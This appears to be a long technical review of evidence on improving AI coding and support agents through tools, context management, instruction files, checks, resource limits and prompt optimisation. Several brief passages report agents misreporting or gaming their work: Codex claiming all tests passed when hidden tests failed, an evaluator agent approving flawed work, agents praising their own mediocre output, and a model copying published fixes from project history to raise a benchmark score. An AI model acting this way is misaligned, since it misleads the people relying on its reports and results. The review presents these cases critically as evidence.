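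The web hosting company Vercel made a more drastic change to its internal agent, which answers staff questions by querying the company's data. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* lists 17 tools in the old version, including ones for planning a query and checking its syntax. The new version has two, one for shell commands and one for running database queries. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, the old version answered four of five test questions and the new one answered all five. Average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and average token use fell by about 40%.

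One extra correct answer out of five is almost no evidence of higher accuracy. The gain in speed is more convincing. The old version spent 724 seconds on the question it failed, but even without that question the new version was about 2.6 times as fast.

Differences in models and tools may explain why special commands beat the shell in SWE-agent but not at Vercel. Vercel's Claude Opus 4.5 is probably far better at using a shell than SWE-agent's GPT-4 Turbo was. SWE-agent's commands also gave the model feedback that the shell did not, whereas many of Vercel's tools took over reasoning that the model could do itself. Vercel also credits its well-organized data files, and warns that an agent with direct access to badly documented data would just produce bad queries faster.

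### How too much text lowers accuracy

Long tool descriptions and outputs matter partly because models can't just ignore the text they don't need. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by inserting irrelevant text between the facts of a short problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation.

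The effect varied a lot between models. When the filler was blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four kinds of task, and a Gemini model improved on math problems. These models are now old, and the tests used single questions rather than agent tasks.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents directly on 15 tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. It kept the instructions the same while increasing the amount of data the agent had to look through. The table shows the share of test cases that each of two models completed, out of 75 at each data length.

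| Data in the environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 65.3% | 52.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7% | 21.3% |

Tasks may get bigger down the table along with context length, because more courses can mean more exams to find. Claude Opus 4.5 can also hold only 200,000 tokens, so some of the text had to be cut at the longest setting. But the traces do show that beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes coding agents in long conversations rereading files and repeating failed calls.

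### Choosing what to keep in context

The strongest evidence for shortening the context comes from an experiment at Microsoft. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter hotel bills into the company's accounting software. The agent had to split each bill into items until the unallocated amount was exactly zero. Each tool response contained 500 to 3,000 tokens of form data, most of which was useless a few steps later.

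They compared three rules for what to keep in the context on the same 50 bills, with five runs of each. One rule kept the full history. Another kept only the five most recent tool calls and their responses, which covers about two items on a bill. The third also had a model summarize the last three messages dropped from the context, recording which forms the agent had opened and what it had entered.

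| Context | Bills completed | Tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours |
| Last five tool calls and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours |

Nothing else differed between the three versions, and the scores came from the records saved in the accounting software rather than from the agent's own reports. The summary contributed more than the deletion did and used very few extra tokens. Lodha and colleagues present the result as strong evidence for only one kind of office task.

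Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found instead that shortening the history made long tasks harder. Nine models worked through artificial exercises, such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with a shortened one.

The results probably differ because the two experiments stored information in different places. The accounting software always shows how much of the bill is left, so an agent that forgets can look again. In Mittal's exercises the balances existed only in the conversation, so the agent had nothing to check the shortened version against. Mittal also used older and mostly weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Deleting old text looks fairly safe only when the agent can recover the information from its environment.

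A team has to decide what to load at the start, what to let the agent look up, what to summarize and what to store in files. The shop could load its short refund policy at the start of every conversation, because every refund depends on it, and leave order records in the database until the agent needs one. Coding agents often load this kind of information from an instruction file in the project's repository. GitHub automated part of this choice by comparing each request with the descriptions of its tools and loading the closest matches. The right tool was already loaded 94.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a fixed list.

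Files are most useful when a task is too long for a single context. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarizing the conversation in place did not fix this, so Anthropic instead started a new agent with an empty context and a file describing the state of the work and the next steps, which did. The file has to be thorough, because the new agent has no other information about the work so far.

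Another approach keeps intermediate tool outputs from entering the context at all. In one LOCA-bench setting, the model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result. Zeng and colleagues found that this made exploration more efficient and reliable, and that context management in general helped the strongest models more than the open ones.

### Checks before the agent finishes

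A shorter context does not stop errors from accumulating. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and the agent never corrects a mistake, then the chance of completing a task of *H* steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = r^{H}$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 16-step task only 44% of the time. Mittal found that this kind of exponential decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. Checks during the work let the agent correct mistakes, so they should help most on long tasks.

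The simplest way for an agent to check its work is to run it and read the errors. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,634 planning problems, in which a model must turn a written description into a program that computes the best plan. With a single attempt, the model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 46.5% across nine benchmarks. When it could run its program and revise it over up to ten rounds, it averaged 65.2%. It saw the program's output and error messages but not the correct answers. Eight other models with more than a billion parameters also improved, though part of the gain comes from the extra computation.

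More structure did not always help. Luo and colleagues also had the model write out the problem formally and update that description as it worked. This added 2.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and used 84% more tokens. It added almost 20 points for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but slightly lowered the score of Qwen3-14B. An older design that divides the work among a manager, a formulator, a programmer and an evaluator scored 60.7% with Qwen3.5-9B, which was lower than the plain loop, and used 2.7 times as many tokens.

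Control flow can also fail because the agent stops too soon. In the hotel bill experiment, GPT-5 sometimes paused to ask for confirmation, and the task stalled because no one was there to answer. It completed 8.0% of the bills. Adding a second model to answer its questions raised that to 71.0%, a far larger gain than any change to the context produced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not stall like this, so the same fix would have helped it little.

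### LangChain's work on Terminal-Bench 2.0

In February 2026, LangChain combined several of these ideas and raised its coding agent's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex (Trivedy, 2026, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*). AI agents read the traces of failed runs and suggested causes, and the team then changed the harness to address those causes.

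| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent reread its own code, decided that it looked right and stopped | Instructions to plan, build, verify and fix, and middleware that sends the agent back to check the task's requirements before it can finish |
| It made mistakes when searching for files and programs | Middleware that maps nearby directories and finds installed tools at the start |
| Its work did not suit automatic tests | Instructions to follow file paths exactly and test unusual cases |
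| It ran out of time | Warnings about the time budget |
| It tried small variations of a failed approach, more than ten times in some traces | Middleware that counts edits to each file and suggests a new approach after too many |
| Maximum reasoning at every step caused timeouts | Maximum reasoning for planning and checking, and less in between |

Trivedy does not report how much each change contributed. *Agentic Harness Engineering* later did so for a harness that an AI had edited. Trivedy compares only reasoning levels. The agent scored 53.9% with maximum reasoning at every step, 63.6% with the next level down, and 66.5% with the mixed setting. The first two scores differ by almost ten points, so a single setting can matter nearly as much as the whole list of changes. The mixed setting's lead of 2.9 points is well within noise.

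The total gain is about 12 tasks, or 1.9 standard errors if the two results are independent. Trivedy does not mention a held-out set, and the traces that guided the changes came from the same benchmark as the final score. Some of the changes also suit a benchmark better than ordinary work. For instance, Trivedy notes that real programming rarely has strict time limits. The check before finishing seems most likely to help elsewhere, because it addresses the most common failure in the traces and does not depend on how the benchmark works.

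### Separate agents for planning, building and evaluation

A final check works poorly if the agent judges its own work too leniently. Anthropic found that its agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications in which a separate agent judges the work.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification that describes what the product should do. It leaves out most technical details, because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it. The generator writes the application in "sprints", working on one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agents agree. For one sprint, which covered a game's level editor, they agreed on 27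 criteria. The evaluator then uses the running application through a web browser, as a customer would, and grades its functionality, visual design, code quality and completeness. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets a list of faults to repair.

In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then justified approving the work anyway. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Anthropic found making the evaluator stricter much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

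The main comparison used one request, for a program for making retro video games, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200, according to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*. In the single agent's game, the characters appeared on screen but ignored the controls. The engineer could play the full system's game, although a wall too high to jump blocked one level.

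This comparison used a single request, and the engineer who built the system also judged the results. The budgets were also very unequal. A fairer comparison would have spent $200 on the single agent, either by running it about 22 times and keeping the best game or by giving it many more hours to test and repair one. The planner also asked for 16 features, so the two versions were not building quite the same product.

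Anthropic later simplified the system for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. It dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the application only after the build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound. Anthropic judged the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could already do reliably alone.

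### Comparing the evidence

The table sets out the main results by how well each study isolated its change.

| Change | Model and test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit command (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo, 300 tasks | 10.3% to 18.0% | Isolated by ablation |
| Shorter history with a summary (Lodha and colleagues) | GPT-5, 50 tasks, five runs each | 71.0% to 91.6% | Isolated, on one kind of task |
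| Running and revising a program (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B, 2,634 problems | 46.5% to 65.2% | Separate comparison, but with more computation |
| Smaller default tool set (GitHub) | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no task count given | Gain of 2 to 5 points | Company's own account, without error margins |
| Rewritten tools (Anthropic) | Claude, internal Slack and Asana tasks | Better than tools written by staff | Company's own account, several changes together |
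| Prompts, middleware and reasoning levels (Trivedy) | GPT-5.2-Codex, 89 tasks | 52.8% to 66.5% | Company's own account, several changes together |
| Two tools in place of 17 (Vercel) | Claude Opus 4.5, five questions | Four correct to five | Company's own account, several changes together |
| Planner, generator and evaluator (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.5, one request | Broken game to playable game | Company's own account, several changes together |

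The sizes of these gains do not show which changes are most effective, because each team started from a different harness and fixed the failures it happened to find. A team whose agent already has clear tools would gain little from rewriting them. The gains also would not simply add up, because two changes can prevent the same failure, as when a linter and a final round of tests would both catch a syntax error.

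Strands Agents reports, with very little detail, that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, when it ran in the company's harness. The model's listed score is 30.16%, from a test that does not allow such a harness. The higher score shows that the model could complete the games with enough support, but not which part of the harness made the difference.

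## How does changing the environment help an agent?

A clearer error message from the refund tool changes the agent's interface, but the shop's payment service works as before. Passing the customer's login status to the payment service changes the environment. One way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to imagine replacing the agent and its harness with another agent or a human employee. The replacement would still benefit from the better environment, but not from the improved interface, which was part of the old harness.

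Some files belong to both. AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, is stored in a project's repository, where any agent can read it, but many harnesses also copy it into the context at the start. Most environment changes do one of four things.

| Purpose | In the shop | In a software project |
|---|---|---|
| Make information findable | Order records show which card the customer used | Design decisions move from chat into the repository |
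| Make errors visible quickly | The payment service rejects a wrong order number at once, not in a nightly report | The agent can start the application and read its logs |
| Make bad actions impossible | The agent's account can refund only the original card, up to the price paid | An automatic check rejects code that breaks the architecture |
| Supply time, memory and permissions | The account may refund $80 without a manager | The test machine has enough memory to finish the tests |

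### OpenAI's million lines of code

In August 2025 a team at OpenAI started a product in an empty repository, with a rule that people would write no code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and internal tools. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that progress was slow at first because the environment was "underspecified". When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what capability was missing and had Codex build it.

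The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file crowded the task and the code out of the context, soon went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines for a `docs` folder, which holds design decisions, product specifications, the database structure, and plans with progress logs. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. The team also adds decisions made in chat or Google Docs to the repository, because Codex can't see them anywhere else.

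As Codex wrote more code, people could not test it fast enough, so the team made it possible to start a separate copy of the application for each change. Codex can click through its copy in a browser, take screenshots, reproduce a bug and confirm the fix. Each copy also has its own logs and performance measurements, so Codex can check for itself whether the service starts in under 800 milliseconds. Some runs on a single task last more than six hours.

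The team also restricted what code Codex could add. Each business area has a fixed set of layers, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Custom linters and tests reject code that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. When written guidance fails to change Codex's behavior, the team turns it into a check.

These checks did not stop all decay, because Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Background agents now look for code that departs from a set of written principles and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

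After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code, and Codex had produced roughly 1,500 merged pull requests (proposed code changes). Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. Hundreds of OpenAI staff had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

Nobody tested that estimate, since no second team built the same product by hand, or with Codex in an ordinary repository. Lopopolo gives no defect rates or cost of running the models, and doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so readers can't tell which changes mattered. Lines and pull requests measure the amount of code, which could rise while its quality falls. Better models may also account for some of the speed, because the team began with GPT-5 and OpenAI released stronger coding models during those months. Lopopolo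 warns that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment, and that nobody knows how the architecture will hold up over several years. The account does show that this way of working can produce a usable product.

### Do instruction files raise success?

Researchers have tested instruction files more than any other part of this approach, usually by running the same tasks with and without the file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared files written by developers with files generated by a model. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared a file that is always in the context with documents the agent can look up. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured time and tokens, but not correctness. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard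 and Albrecht, 2026) revised each file after the agent failed practice tasks. The most recent test, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), used one page of general coding rules.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 300 from SWE-bench Lite, 138 from smaller projects | Down 0.5 and 2 points, within noise | Up 20% and 23% |
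| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | The same four | The 138 from smaller projects | Up 2.4 points, within noise | Up by as much as 19% |
| Khatri, file always in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.5 | 15; 17 (three runs each) | 53.3% to 55.6%; 58.8% to 56.9% | Little overall change |
| Lulla and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 124 small code changes | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6% |
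| Shepard and Albrecht | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 500, four runs each | 25.5% to 33.0% | 56% more prompt tokens |
| Dhuri | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex; three other agents | Three-step tasks in 12 to 20 small repositories | 99.0% to 67.7%; changes under 2.5 points for the others | Up about 4% for Claude Code |

The results were weak even though agents followed the files. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Most generated files contained an overview of the repository, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner. A capable agent can probably find it just as quickly by searching.

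Khatri looked at attempts that had narrowly failed and found mistakes of skill rather than missing facts. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then retried. Letting the agent look up documents when it needed them, which resembles OpenAI's table of contents, did not raise success either. But the experiment had only 17 tasks, too few to rule out a useful gain. It would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

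One fact did seem to save work. The instruction file for one of Khatri's projects included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt was 23% shorter. Khatri found this pattern after the experiment, in only five tasks.

The studies disagree about efficiency. Lulla and colleagues found shorter runs, while Gloaguen and colleagues found more steps and higher costs for every agent. This may be partly because they measured different things, since the median *total* number of tokens hardly changed in the study by Lulla and colleagues. They also used small tasks, with at most 100 changed lines each. They checked only that a sample of 50 results looked plausible, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

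The clearest gain came from instruction files revised after failures. In Shepard and Albrecht's method, a model invents ten bugs in a project, tries to fix each one using the current instructions, judges the attempts and edits the file. It repeats this three to five times and keeps the file under 3,000 characters. The agent reached 28.3% with the unrevised file, so more than half of the gain came from the revisions. It produced a patch that the tests could evaluate in 56.2% of cases, up from 41.7%, but about 59% of those patches were correct, as before. The file apparently helped the agent find the right part of the code more than it helped it fix the bug. In many of the tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the revised file, the bug report named one part of the program but the fault was in another.

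This model was small and could process only 16,000 tokens at a time, so it probably had more to gain from directions than the stronger agents in the other studies. The method also worked poorly with a second small model.

Dhuri's result shows how a reasonable rule can do harm. The page had one rule to add idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognize a repeated request, and another to do exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first rule and wrote programs that required keys the tasks had not specified, so the programs failed the hidden tests. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that all tests had passed. Its own tests had, but more than half of the hidden tests failed. Those 11 steps come from four repositories, with one run each, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

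Together, the studies support writing a short file of facts that the agent can't easily discover, such as an unusual build command, and testing each addition. Gloaguen and colleagues give similar advice.

Tidier code may also make a project easier to search. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built a cleaner and a messier version of each of six repositories and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks in both versions, for 660 runs in total. The success rate was about the same, at 91.3% for clean code and 92.1% for messy code. On clean code the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token saving is less certain than it might seem from 660 runs, because the clean version used fewer input tokens on only 16 of the 27 tasks where cleanliness could matter. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which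 sells software for finding untidy code.

### Fast errors and blocked actions

A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reports many errors within seconds. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026) tested 16 models on 699 C programming tasks. It compared giving each model a single attempt with giving it the compiler's errors and up to five attempts. With the errors, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that gain may come from the extra attempts alone, and a program that compiles can still give wrong answers.

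Developers can use the same idea to enforce written rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used AI models to convert the rules in AGENTS.md files into 788 programs that check an agent's work. Some examine the code, and others intercept commands before they run. For example, if the rules forbid `npm run compile`, the command fails and the agent sees which rule it broke. GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 repair tasks under three conditions.

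| How the agent received the rules | Final code with no detected violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 67.0% | 159 |
| Text, with comments from an AI critic | 50.3% | 157 |
| Text, with automatic checks | 88.3% | 172 |

The rise in compliance partly reflects the scoring, because the same checks guided the agent and judged its work. People who reviewed a sample of violations the checks had flagged in existing code agreed with about 83% of them. The number of solved tasks is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks it had failed with text alone and failed 9 it had solved with text alone. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Extra attempts can't easily explain the gain, because the AI critic also allowed up to five rounds of correction and did not help.

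A block works even when the agent ignores an instruction. Dhuri put a filter in front of a test service, and it stopped every forbidden request. Agents made too few of these requests to show whether written rules reduce them. Blocks can also prevent legitimate work. Sharma's system applies "Use pnpm" by blocking other package managers everywhere, even if whoever wrote it meant only one folder. In the shop, a rule that refunds may go only to the original card would stop most fraud, but it would also block refunds to customers whose cards have expired. The shop would need a way to pass such cases to a human employee.

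### Resources and easier tests

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's test system treated that amount as a strict limit and stopped any attempt that exceeded it, even briefly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six limits using the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
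|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the added resources must have let the agent solve tasks in new ways. On one statistics task, some models installed large data analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the calculation themselves and stayed within the limit. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

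Extra memory can be a real improvement or just make a test easier. If the shop's coding agent keeps running out of memory on real work, a larger machine lets it finish more of that work. But if one company tests its agent without limits and another tests under strict ones, a six-point gap gives customers little evidence of which agent is better. A team should therefore test with the resources the agent will have in use. For benchmarks, Anthropic recommends a guaranteed amount of memory with a higher cutoff, and suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match.

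Access to information can also make a test easier, as with RHO's instruction to search a project's history for existing fixes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing access to legitimate documentation. Still, much of the higher score would not carry over to real work, because a new bug in the shop's website has no published fix to find.

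### Diagnosing a repeated failure

Suppose a coding agent maintains the shop's website, and 12 of its last 40 changes to the checkout broke the tax calculation. In all 12 traces, the agent starts the full test suite, the sandbox stops the tests after ten minutes, and the agent submits its change anyway. The team considers three repairs to the environment.

- It could add a line to AGENTS.md naming a separate tax test that takes 20 seconds.
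- It could run that test automatically at every submission and return any failure to the agent.
- It could raise the time limit to 30 minutes, in case the full suite only needs longer.

The team reruns the 12 failed tasks five times with each change alone and five times with no change, because some tasks would pass on a second try anyway. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. For each run, the team records whether a tax test finished before the final submission and whether the tax was correct. The results might look like this.

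| Version | Tax test finished | Tax correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Line in AGENTS.md | 54 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Automatic test | 60 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Longer time limit | 7 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These results would suggest that the agent lacked information, because once it knew about the short test, it usually ran it and fixed the errors it found. More time made almost no difference, so the full suite must be stalling for another reason, perhaps waiting for a payment service that the sandbox can't reach. If the first count had risen only when the test ran automatically, the agent would probably be skipping tests it knows about, and the team would need to enforce the test. If the tests had finished but the tax had stayed wrong, the agent would be seeing the error but unable to fix it, and none of the three changes would be enough.

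Before keeping either successful change, the team should also check for regressions like the one in Dhuri's experiment.

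## How much data does this need, and when is it better to train the model?

Testing the three repairs to the shop's website took 12 distinct tasks and 240 rollouts. Reinforcement learning typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts for a new task, according to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Running another rollout of an existing task needs only computing time, but someone has to collect each new task and write a verifier for it.

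### What one failed attempt can teach

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the rewards. Attempt *i* gets an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the support agent attempts the kettle refund 12 times and succeeds twice. Each success gets an advantage of about +2.2 and each failure about −0.4. The training program then makes everything the model wrote in the two successes more probable, including the greeting, and everything it wrote in the ten failures less probable. Nothing in these numbers points to the identity check. The check stands out only after many groups, because successes keep including it and failures keep leaving it out.

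If all 12 attempts fail, every reward is the same and the group provides no training signal. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in about 89% of groups. A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information. At a success rate of *p*, it averages −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is at most one bit and only 0.29 bits when *p* is 5%.

The trace of a single failure contains the skipped check, the 403 and the false promise. A model can write "verify identity before calling the refund tool" after reading that one trace, because its training already covered what identity checks are for. Verifiers often produce useful text, such as a compiler's error message, but GRPO uses only the final score.

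*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the examples matter. In each round, a model reads 32 failed and 32 successful attempts at writing database queries or Python functions, then proposes changes to the prompt that produced them. On BIRD-SQL, a database benchmark, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 59.4% to 63.6%. Without the example attempts, the final rate was 59.2%, so testing rewritten prompts and keeping the best ones did not help by itself. On a Python benchmark, about half of the gain remained without the examples.

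A written diagnosis can be wrong, and even a correct one helps only if the model can do what the new instruction asks.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts in an agent or a chain of model calls. The team supplies the starting prompts, a training set and a validation set (both part of the search set), and a function that returns a score and written comments for each attempt.

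1. GEPA runs the starting prompts on every validation task and records the scores.
2. It chooses a version to improve. For each validation task it finds the versions with the highest score, and it drops any version that another one equals or beats overall. It then picks one at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks.
3. It runs the chosen version on three training tasks and collects the traces, scores and comments.
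4. A model reads this material, works out what went wrong, and rewrites one prompt. If the agent has several prompts, they take turns.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it if the average score does not improve.
6. If the score does improve, GEPA tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best validation average.

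The test on three tasks saves many rollouts. With 300 validation tasks, a rejected rewrite uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306.

Step 2 keeps useful lessons that an average would hide. Suppose one refund prompt handles 30 of 40 validation tasks but always gets damaged goods wrong, and another handles only 20 but gets damaged goods right. A method that always improved the prompt with the highest score would lose the second one. In a comparison on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues found that choosing by validation task raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the best version.

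The resulting prompts can be detailed. The starting prompt for the second search in a question-answering system was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of one parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

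The main comparison used Qwen3 8B on six tasks. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on each.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead, in points | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (hiding private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 5.2 | 2,426 |
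| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 2.7 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 5.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's lead over GRPO is more than three standard errors on HotpotQA and HoVer, which is well beyond noise, and its lead on PUPA is probably real. The other three gaps could be due to chance. On AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, GRPO leads by fewer than two problems.

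On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA used comments that listed the documents the agent still had to find, while GRPO had only the score. This supports the argument for written feedback, but also means a team whose verifier returns only "fail" should expect a smaller advantage from GEPA.

The GRPO runs may also have been weak. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point after 24,000 rollouts, while MIPROv2, an older prompt optimizer, gained 13. That looks more like bad tuning than a limit of reinforcement learning, although Agrawal and colleagues did try several training settings by hand. Most of their runs trained only a small set of added weights, but they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. The experiment shows that rewriting prompts can beat a modest training run, but not how GEPA would compare with the much larger runs, of up to hundreds of thousands of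 rollouts, that they cite from other work.

The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 of the 3,593 rollouts in its full search. Counting all the rollouts in each search, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO.

GEPA also works on models whose weights the team can't access. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86.

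Later tests have found smaller gains. Lu and colleagues ran GEPA with GPT-5 on four benchmarks of database queries and Python functions, and it added 2.2 to 7.4 points. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA significantly raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8% (a statistically significant gain). A prompt written by hand added 2.0 points, which was within noise. Part of GEPA's gain came from formatting, because the new prompt asked for only the final answer, in the exact form the verifier expected. This turned near misses into matches and cut response time by 30%. GEPA's result comes from a single optimization run, so another run might do better or worse.

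Neither test repeats the comparison with GRPO training of the same model, so that result still rests on the original experiment.

The evidence is mixed on whether a prompt tuned for one model works well on another. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt tuned for DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on that model, but handwritten prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

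### Growing lists of lessons

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time, which can erase earlier lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case with another method, which rewrites its notes after each task. The notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

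The paper's own method, ACE, instead keeps a "playbook" of short, separate entries. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with counts of how often it helped or harmed. After the agent attempts a task, a model reads the trace and extracts lessons, and another model call turns them into new or revised entries. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text. The program also removes entries that mean nearly the same thing as another entry.

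On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE used 357 rollouts and took under three hours, compared with 1,434 rollouts and 15 hours for GEPA. ACE reached 57.2% even without reference answers, because the apps returned errors when a step failed.

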